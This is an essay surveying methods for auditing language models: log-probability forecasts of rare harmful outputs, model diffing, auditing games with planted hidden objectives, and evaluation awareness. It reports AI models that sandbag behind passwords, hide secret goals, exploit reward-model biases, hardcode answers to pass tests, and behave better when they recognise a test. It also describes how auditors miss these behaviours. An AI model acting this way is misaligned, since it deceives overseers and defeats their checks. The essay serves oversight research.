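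If p is the largest probability expected among n prompts, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. Suppose p is 0.000006 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 0.00012 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −log p falls from 12 to 9, so ten times as many prompts multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases would lower it to 6.75 and then 5.06. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore have a p of about 0.006, 50 times as high as the riskiest of the 1,000. The researchers fit the line to the ten largest probabilities they observe.

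The researchers tested their forecasts on Claude models with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, and scored one fixed harmful sentence for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

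A harmful answer can also be unlikely on each prompt but likely across many. If 500,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

Scoring one fixed sentence takes little compute, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looking for a revealing keyword. The largest probabilities still mostly followed the expected line, and the forecasts were about as good as before or better. The researchers also forecast how often a system prompt would make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in two-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst prompt. They caution that these choices may not match what the model does when it can answer freely.

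All these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not hold because attackers adapt. The experiments covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and could compute any score. An outsider without access to scores would have to pay for the sampled version, which took over a million answers.

### Comparing two models' scores

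Fine-tuning can add a behaviour that appears too rarely for ordinary tests to catch. If an auditor has scores from the model before and after fine-tuning, the difference can be exaggerated until the behaviour becomes common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes this approach. For two models M and N, the exaggerated model has log-probabilities

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) + c$$

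where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives M, setting it to −1 gives N, and values above 0 exaggerate whatever distinguishes M from N.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and fine-tuning has raised the log-odds of the harmful one from −9 to −7. The harmful answer now has a probability of 0.09%, so an auditor would see it about once in 1,100 samples. Adding α = 3 times the change of 2 raises the log-odds to −7 + 3 × 2 = −1, and the harmful answer then appears 27% of the time.

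Exaggerating a behaviour helps an auditor find it but doesn't show how often the real model produces it. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate the real rate by mixing the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant. They report needing a thirtieth as many samples as ordinary counting. The same α has different effects on different fine-tunes, so *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures how far the exaggerated model has moved from the base model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For six fine-tunes of one model, tested on the same prompt and failure, the relationship between KL divergence and failure rate followed roughly the same curve over four orders of magnitude.

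An auditor can look for the effects of fine-tuning without guessing which prompts will reveal them. *Diff Mining* (2026) collects logits on ordinary text from the model before and after fine-tuning, then looks for tokens that became more or less likely. These tokens can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text is about something else. Similarly, in logprob tracking, a single step of training shifted the response to the prompt "x". *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a similar contrast to steer generation towards implanted behaviour.

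These methods suit open-weight models best, because the auditor needs the scores both versions give after the same text, and companies with closed models seldom offer the version from before fine-tuning. Comparing what the two models write is a fair substitute when the differences are large. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), such a comparison recognised a model that had been fine-tuned to give harmful advice, and found undocumented differences between two Gemini releases. But it missed a model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman, as did a more elaborate method that analysed the written answers with a separate model.

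An auditor can also score one model's text with another model, even if the audited model's API returns no scores. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses an open base model to compare how probable the audited model's written answers are under two hypotheses about its intentions. If the hypotheses start out equally likely and the log-likelihood ratio is Λ, the first has probability 1/(1 + e^−Λ), or 95% for Λ = 3. The raw scores overstate the evidence and need correcting. After a correction fitted on the audited model's own answers, totals over 30 answers slightly understated the evidence.

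### When the first token misleads

Many audits ask for a one-token answer and use its score to measure the model's behaviour. This works only if the model would have begun its answer with that token. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared six chat models' written answers to opinion-survey questions with the options that had the highest first-token scores. The two differed on 66% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, often because the model refused to answer, and on 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

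The format of the prompt could also distort the scores. When the prompt included an example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token scores of the largest Llama 2 favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. On a set of moral questions, the smallest Llama 2 refused to answer any of them in writing, but its first-token scores still implied an answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt, except where the two methods agreed.

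Those models are old, and newer ones probably follow format instructions better. But first-token probabilities can still reveal little about the answer, because they may only reflect how the model usually begins. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its 20th most likely about 3 in 10 million. Forcing the model to start with the 20th most likely token hardly changed how often it got the answer right.

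By the same figures, any token missing from a top-20 list has a probability below 3 in 10 million, which is a useful bound for a test of a few thousand prompts. Over a billion similar requests, one such token could still appear up to 300 times. The bound is much weaker where the distribution is flatter. If the 20th token has a probability of 1%, a missing token could come up almost once in every hundred answers. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem because they could score any sentence they chose.

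### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought z before its answer y. The probability of the answer to a question x is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose 70% of the chains lead to a "yes" with probability 0.99, and the other 30% with probability 0.02. The true probability of a "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70, but an auditor who looks at one run sees either 0.99 or 0.02.

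Averaging the scores over many runs gives the right figure. In this example, however, it takes only about 6% fewer runs than counting written answers to reach the same precision, because the reasoning has already resolved almost all the uncertainty about the answer. Scores have a large advantage over samples only when most of the uncertainty remains at the token the auditor scores.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured how reasoning affects the probabilities of answer tokens in models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, these probabilities were often the best guide to which answers were correct. With reasoning, accuracy usually rose, but the probabilities became a worse guide. In one example, the model's confidence rose as its reasoning converged on three inches, although the correct answer was two. The paper concludes that the probabilities increasingly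 reflect agreement with the model's own reasoning. Sampling ten answers and checking how many agreed remained reliable, and this requires only the text of the answers.

Some GPT-6 models provide log-probabilities only when reasoning is switched off. The score is then meaningful again, but it applies to a different mode of the model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared the two modes in several open models and found that 70% to 97% of prompts got the same safety label with and without reasoning. A test without reasoning is therefore informative about the reasoning mode, but it can be wrong for up to three prompts in ten. Reasoning also didn't make the models consistently safer. It mostly reduced wrongful refusals while increasing harmful compliance, or the reverse.

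An auditor who can see the reasoning can learn more by resampling it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, generate many continuations, and compare the resulting decisions. If 20% of continuations started just before a sentence end in a harmful action, and 80% of those started just after it do, that sentence marks a turning point. The method needs no scores, but it requires many samples and an interface that reveals the reasoning and lets the auditor have the model continue it.

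The problem is worse for agents, because the text before each decision also includes the results of earlier actions. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. But the risk usually varies between steps. An error message at step 12 may lead the agent to take a shortcut at step 40 that it would not otherwise have taken. Scores from a run without the error message don't include that risk, and the auditor must simulate a run with the message before scoring it.

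Averaging the scores over a whole run helps little. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) pools the log-probabilities of all the tokens that research agents wrote, as a rough estimate of their confidence. In a run of 10,000 tokens, a decisive token with a probability of 50% lowers the average by only 0.00007. Scoring each important action separately, as Liao and colleagues did for tool choices, is better, but it covers only the situations the auditor thought to construct. An agent may also act differently if it recognises the situation as a test. To estimate how often an agent will do harm over a long task, the auditor still has to run the whole task many times.

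## Do auditors with the weights find hidden behaviour that others miss?

Auditors can't try every prompt, so even one who runs a task many times can miss a model that misbehaves only for certain customers or on certain topics. Looking inside the model should help, and since 2025 researchers have tested this by planting hidden behaviours in models and giving auditors different tools to find them. In the two most direct comparisons, the best text-based tools beat the best tools that read the model's internals. Newer tools that need the weights have since caught up, and these tests don't cover some of the best reasons for wanting the weights.

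### The argument for weights

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and their case relies heavily on the search for failures. An auditor with gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, while one without them has to use trial and error. They point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on an open model, which produced prompts that also worked on the closed ones. This shows that gradients are powerful, but also that an auditor who lacks a model's gradients can sometimes use another model's. The researchers accept that some query-only attacks do about as well on language models. However, gradient searches find different failures, often triggered by gibberish that no person would think to type.

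The weights might also help to show that a failure is absent, which no finite number of queries can prove. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't pander. In practice, a capable model's activations almost certainly encode what the user just said, so some classifier would usually succeed. As with the probes discussed earlier, that success would not show that the model uses the information.

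Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier evidence that ten training examples were enough to break GPT-3.5's safeguards. An auditor who only writes prompts could therefore badly underestimate what someone could do with a stolen model or one that customers can fine-tune. According to the paper, Meta's own testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include such tampering, although anyone can download and alter those models.

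All this describes what an auditor could do with the weights. It doesn't measure how much more the auditor would find.

### Secrets planted in small models

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed instructions hidden in its prompt as Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The third answered every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man). A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

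The best methods used only text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which helps because secrecy training mostly shaped what the model says as the assistant. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instructions and the user's sex. Almost no method worked on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

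Other auditors received readings of the model's internals from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into thousands of features, ideally with one recognisable topic each. These readings usually helped, but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it. The readings raised the auditor's success rate considerably in most settings when the prompts were ordinary questions that made the model use the secret.

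The result of such a contest also depends on how the researchers train the model. In an earlier draft of the paper, the tools that read the model's internals looked unrealistically good because narrow training on the secret had biased the activations towards it. The researchers then added ten unrelated training examples for every relevant one, and much of their advantage disappeared.

### AuditBench

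The broadest comparison comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

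| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Best tool that uses internals | 44% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the top three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
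| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the 44% figure, using the same benchmark. In raw text completion, the model continues a piece of text without the usual markers that separate user from assistant. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them, and gives the results to the agent. Without the helper, the three best methods were no better than ordinary chat. How the agent used its access therefore mattered more than whether that access included the weights.

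The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Some models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. To stop the models from confessing, the researchers either trained them on evasive answers alone or used a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. The next table shows how the agent's success rate changed from ordinary chat when it also had a tool that uses the model's internals, averaged over five such tools.

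| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Evasive answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these five tools made almost no difference on average. The best text-based tool, raw completion with a helper, was not reliable either. It found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups trained on documents, but its overall 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% in the groups trained on conversations. This makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its own flaws will tend to reproduce them when it continues raw text. Real flaws seldom come with 40,000 documents describing them, so the 58.0% probably overstates how well raw completion would find them. On the hardest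 group, trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

### Why useful tools often didn't help

An agent can fail to reach the right conclusion even when a tool produces the right evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes.

Agents often neglected a tool or used it badly. They never tried raw completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When agents could prefill replies, they often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

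Noisy tools also misled agents. When the researchers steered a model towards honesty by adding a vector to its activations, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read summaries of automated tests asked the model about a third as many questions of their own.

Good evidence helped only if the agents interpreted it correctly. One model passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

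Tools that use a model's internals helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the text-based tools with a helper reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No tool that used internals helped with this one, but when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had taught it to the model.

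The benchmark doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so an agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Clients would soon stop hiring an auditor whose accusations were wrong that often.

### Human teams and fine-tuning

Human teams have played a similar game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden aim, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The model's training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that the reward models used to grade AI answers share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the hidden aim. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues note that success in earlier audits of this model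 depended crucially on access to its training data (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The game is therefore better evidence for letting auditors search the data than for giving them the weights.

Auditors with access to the weights misclassified four of five models in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. The auditing team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and train probes on the models' activations. It identified one sandbagger but missed the other and accused all three honest models, whereas calling every model honest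 would have classified three of the five correctly.

Probes did better than reading transcripts, and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers on many tasks. They also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the team couldn't tell which detections to trust. Sheshadri and colleagues rightly cite this game as showing that query access was not enough, but access to activations was not enough either.

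The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Training on one correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This helped the team catch the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because a single example sometimes improved honest models too. If a model's score rises from 40% to 60% after one example, the model may have been hiding its ability or may just have learned what kind of answer the test required.

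This matters less to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since the higher score is the relevant one either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of fine-tuning for removing possible sandbagging, not for detecting it. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, didn't work, so the auditor needs correct answers to the same kind of question. These may be hard to find for abilities beyond those of human experts. The researchers also warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals.

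### None of these contests tested scores

The comparisons so far have been between text and internals. Cywiński and colleagues define black-box access as choosing the input tokens and sampling the next ones. AuditBench's text-based tools return generated text. The sandbagging team relied on transcripts and prompts when it was not using activations or fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents could talk to the model, read its internals and search its training data. No auditor in these experiments had output scores as a separate tool, so the 58.0% and 44% in AuditBench don't measure what an auditor with scores would have found.

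The text-based tools also required access that an ordinary account often doesn't provide. Cywiński and colleagues describe it as non-standard to let a model continue a half-written user message, and raw completion requires an interface that leaves out the chat format. An auditor who can only chat should expect a result closer to the 35.5%.

Scores might have helped with some of these secrets. An auditor could prefill a reply with "The user is a" and see from one request whether "woman" or "man" is more likely, even if the model would have written something evasive. In the secret-word game, an auditor who also had the original model's scores could look for a word whose probability had dropped unusually far. Nobody in these studies tried either approach. However, Taylor and colleagues found that sandbaggers were harder to catch when they had learned to imitate a weaker model's whole probability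 distribution and not just its chosen tokens. The scores of those sandbaggers would probably look like the weaker model's.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Diff Mining*, the method described earlier that looks in ordinary text for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely, such as "cake" after training on false facts about baking. The researchers compared it with a method that looks for differences in the two models' activations. To make the task harder, they mixed the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Comparing scores revealed more relevant tokens than comparing activations at every ratio, and an agent built on GPT-5 identified the subject of the fine-tuning more accurately with the scores. On models with many planted biases, one pass over the text found tokens related to more than a third of the biases.

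In this contest, a method that uses only output scores beat one that needs the weights. But the auditor needed scores for the whole vocabulary from both versions of the model. The researchers think their method won partly because it uses changes among unlikely tokens, which a top-20 list leaves out.

### Newer tools that use the weights

Better tools have followed the early ones in AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues trained an "introspection adapter", a small add-on to the weights that makes a model describe its own behaviours. They made nearly 600 copies of one model, each with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter to make every copy report its own. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new version of the same model and ask whether it has any unusual behaviours.

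With the adapter, AuditBench's agent found 59% of the planted behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but they don't include the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for raw completion with a helper. With 896 runs per tool, chance alone would produce differences of about 2 points, so the adapter and raw completion are practically tied. The adapter did have some clearer successes.

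- It made a copy of the model with the hidden aim admit to 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never named the aim behind them.
- Nine models had secretly learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter revealed that seven of them no longer refused such requests, though it didn't mention the codes.
- The two sandbaggers that had defeated the human team described sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers. Similar models that did not sandbag did so in 15.8%, so this is a useful hint but not a reliable test.

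The adapter is much better at reporting behaviours that a model acquired after the adapter was trained. Two test models reported these behaviours in 22% and 26% of their answers, compared with 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already present in the original model. This is a serious weakness for auditing a new frontier model, whose worst behaviours may be present from the start. *WaXup* (2026) tries to improve such adapters with extra training examples, made by merging pairs of models with different known behaviours.

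Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic use a pair of language models called a natural language autoencoder. One model, V, describes an activation h in words, and the other, R, tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training makes the average reconstruction error as small as possible:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so V learns to include it. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

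The researchers tested this tool on the model with the hidden aim. With it, their auditing agent could identify the aim without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, for example, the descriptions of its activations might mention known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on similarly general data didn't help.

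This is probably the best evidence so far that the weights can reveal something text doesn't, but it has limits. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found. It also didn't reveal the hidden aim when the researchers read a later layer of the network. When the agent could search the original pretraining data, it often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

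The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, a description may include a particular Korean king when the text only discusses Korean history. Broad themes are more reliable, especially if they recur over several tokens. The tool takes a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after some preliminary training, and each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe.

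### From planted behaviours to natural ones

All these contests use behaviours that researchers planted, and nobody knows how well the results apply to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal representations, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually over long training. Cywiński and colleagues expect natural secrets to be more spread out inside the model and therefore harder for their methods to extract. Text-based tools may also do worse on natural flaws, which don't come with training documents that the model can recite. The success rates therefore probably overstate how well both kinds of tool would find natural flaws, and nobody has measured which kind's rate would fall more.

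In one natural case that Anthropic has described, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The behaviour was already visible in the text. Reading the activations helped to explain it, but confirming the explanation required the training data.

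### Models that recognise tests

A stronger argument for access to internals is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that this undermines conclusions from evaluations unless testers address it. An auditor with text-only access can tell that the model has recognised the test only if the model mentions it.

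Anthropic documented such awareness in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, removed the tests that openly mentioned evaluation, and used descriptions of the model's activations to look for signs that it thought it was being tested. It found signs in the text or the activations in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the 7.6%, the text didn't mention a test. In one scenario, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium from an online black market. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the description of its activations referred to a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

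False alarms don't seem to explain the result. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, the same method found unspoken awareness in only seven (0.3%). Still, most of those sessions were probably less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake. A second, probe-based method agreed only weakly with the first.

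Anthropic also took an early version of the model and suppressed the internal representations associated with being tested, to see whether the awareness affected behaviour. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped more with misuse. Suppressing unrelated representations generally had smaller effects. No serious deception appeared. Ordinary tests had therefore made this model look somewhat safer than it was, but they hadn't hidden a fundamentally different pattern of behaviour.

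Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) concludes from results like these that outside evaluators should assume every test that only queries the model is affected. Apollo tests models for the leading companies, so it would benefit from deeper access, but much of the paper's evidence comes from Anthropic. Apollo wants evaluators to be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune it, test versions with fewer safeguards, and suppress its awareness of tests if the company does so itself.

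Auditors can do some of this without the weights. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. An evaluator could repeat this through an interface that shows the reasoning and accepts edits to it.

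Auditors can also make their tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were within the noise. An auditor who can't see the activations could do the same, but would struggle to tell whether it had worked.

One option is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. With score access, the auditor could read the probability of "yes" directly and compare it across versions of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this follow-up question. It may prompt the model to notice clues it had overlooked while answering, and it relies on the model to report honestly, which a model that was deceiving its testers might not do.

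## Can auditors get deeper access without being handed the weights?

An auditor can read a model's activations, or only its full scores, without having a copy of the weights. In an arrangement called structured access, the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets the auditor run certain kinds of analysis through an interface.

Shevlane (2022) observed in *Structured Access* that a model is both information and a tool. If a company releases the weights, people can copy, retrain and share them, and the company can't take them back. If people can use the model only through an interface, the company can monitor how they use it, change the rules and withdraw access. Releasing only part of the information rarely works as a substitute. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't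 generate any text without that code, but those who found replacement code online could use the model without restriction.

Shevlane was mainly concerned with customers who might misuse a model, but also suggested that academics could run interpretability tests on private models "at arm's length". Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, turned this suggestion into a plan for outside research. They reviewed published safety work, interviewed AI researchers about what they needed, and proposed that companies give each project only the minimum access it requires.

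### From a research API to a visit

The smallest step up from a public API is a research API. Bucknall and Trager wanted it to offer full logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, more information about each model, continued access to old versions, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. An auditor with this access could run most of the score-based tests described so far, including those that compare a model before and after fine-tuning, without seeing the weights or activations. The company would have to keep old models running and might need a separate, more secure system, which would be less efficient than the commercial one.

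Bucknall and Trager left activations out of their proposal because activations are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. A company can still offer remote computation, in which the auditor sends code to the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, name NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric as projects that support such work on large models. OpenMined has proposed that auditors write their code against mock data and that the company then run it on the real system. Auditors could use remote computation to train probes or to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested.

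The weights are safe only if the interface limits what it returns. Scores alone reveal the final matrix W only up to an unknown transformation. If the auditor also sees the final internal vectors for h suitable prompts, as the columns of a matrix H, and the full logits Q, that protection disappears:

$$W = Q H^{-1}$$

In the toy model, an auditor who sees that g = 1 can tell that W is (2, 1, 0) and not (20, 10, 0). Bucknall and Trager warn more generally that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights fairly easily. A safer interface would train the auditor's probe on the company's servers and return only the probe's predictions. But the auditor would have to plan each analysis in advance and would find it much harder to explore the model freely.

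With hosted fine-tuning, the auditor uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the auditor queries the result. This would be enough for the test that restored the hidden abilities of sandbagging models. The company pays for a training run and for hosting an extra copy, which may no longer refuse any request. The auditor also needs to know how the company trained the copy. Without those details, the auditor can't tell whether a failure to unlock an ability means that the model lacks it or that the training was too weak.

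A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer where even the machine's operator can't read or change what is running. The company can load its weights and the auditor can load secret test questions without either seeing the other's data. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect both sides' data, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that ran a compressed Llama 3 model on Amazon's servers. The prototype was slow and expensive because it had to use ordinary processors, but the paper estimates that suitable AI chips could cut the overhead to about five times. Both sides have to trust the hardware vendor, and a breach of one enclave could expose both sides' data.

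Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work on the company's premises, where they can use the weights directly without taking anything away. They think this is currently unfeasible as a general requirement, because no international body has the authority to inspect and governments may suspect foreign visitors of spying. A company can still invite auditors voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues point to precautions used in other industries, such as escorts, document rooms, staff screening and temporary accounts. These take up employees' time, and a company near a release date may have little to spare.

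### Why companies withhold even scores

Companies have real security reasons for withholding scores. Scores can reveal a model's architecture, help competitors copy it and help attackers defeat its safeguards. It is less clear how much each form of access adds to the risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the effect of access on model theft as an open research question. In a project supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert have since rated the risks of different kinds of access (*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026), but their ratings are "merely indicative" and rest on published research, reported incidents and expert workshops.

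Architectural leakage is the easiest objection to answer, because measuring a model's width takes far more requests than most audits. A width of 4,096 requires the scores of about 4,100 tokens after each of about 4,100 prompts. This takes about 885,000 requests, even if the API returns 20 scores per request and logit bias affects them. A limit of 10,000 requests a day would make this take nearly three months, while an auditor who checks hourly for changes needs only 24 requests a day. An attacker could get around the limit by opening a hundred accounts, so it works only if the company knows who its customers are.

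Rate limits can still slow an audit if the API doesn't score supplied text. At 10,000 requests a day, an auditor could score 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each in one day if the API accepted whole texts for scoring. Reconstructing the scores one token at a time would take five million requests, or 500 days.

Copying by distillation is harder to prevent, because it also works with text. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through queries as medium, and cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied OpenAI's models this way. But they put text and logits in the same category, so the rating doesn't show how much scores add to the risk. Contracts that forbid training on the outputs and limits on query volume address copying directly.

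One measure Hurel and colleagues suggest, a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging during an evaluation, could damage an audit. If the ban kept auditors from storing scores, they could not compare today's model with next month's, and nobody could check their calculations. It would do less harm to forbid auditors to train models on the scores and require them to delete the data by an agreed date.

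The objection about attacks is the most serious, because an auditor testing safeguards uses scores the same way an attacker does. No rounding or filtering can stop the attacker without affecting the auditor, so the company has to decide whom to trust. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of bypassing safeguards as high for queries and only medium for read access to the model's internals. This order is odd, probably because their definition of high risk is based on whether the access is a main route for the attack, not on how much it would help a skilled attacker. Overall, they consider queries among the least risky kinds of access and changes to a model's internals, including fine-tuning, the riskiest.

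Coarser scores are a reasonable compromise for public accounts. If an API rounds log-probabilities to one decimal place, each score is off by at most 0.05. Over a 500-token text, independent rounding errors would shift the average by about 0.001, while a single exposure to the text in training raises it by about 0.02, so tests on long texts should mostly still work. Rounding loses the most information for probabilities near 1. Every probability above about 0.95 becomes a log-probability of zero, so a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 disappears. Rounding could also hide the small changes that a one-token monitoring test relies on.

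An API can also add random noise to its scores. If it adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reply, an auditor can reduce that to 0.01 by averaging 100 replies, but so can an attacker. If the noise is the same every time for a given prompt, averaging helps neither of them. The auditor can still compare scores for the same prompt before and after a suspected change, but comparisons between two prompts, as in bias tests, become less precise.

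Companies can reserve exact scores for vetted accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic already run access programmes for outside researchers, several of which appear in *After the Award* (2026). Vetting gives auditors the most detailed data, but it also lets the company identify which requests come from auditors, so a dishonest company could serve them a better-behaved model than the public gets.

### Do the scores come from the deployed model?

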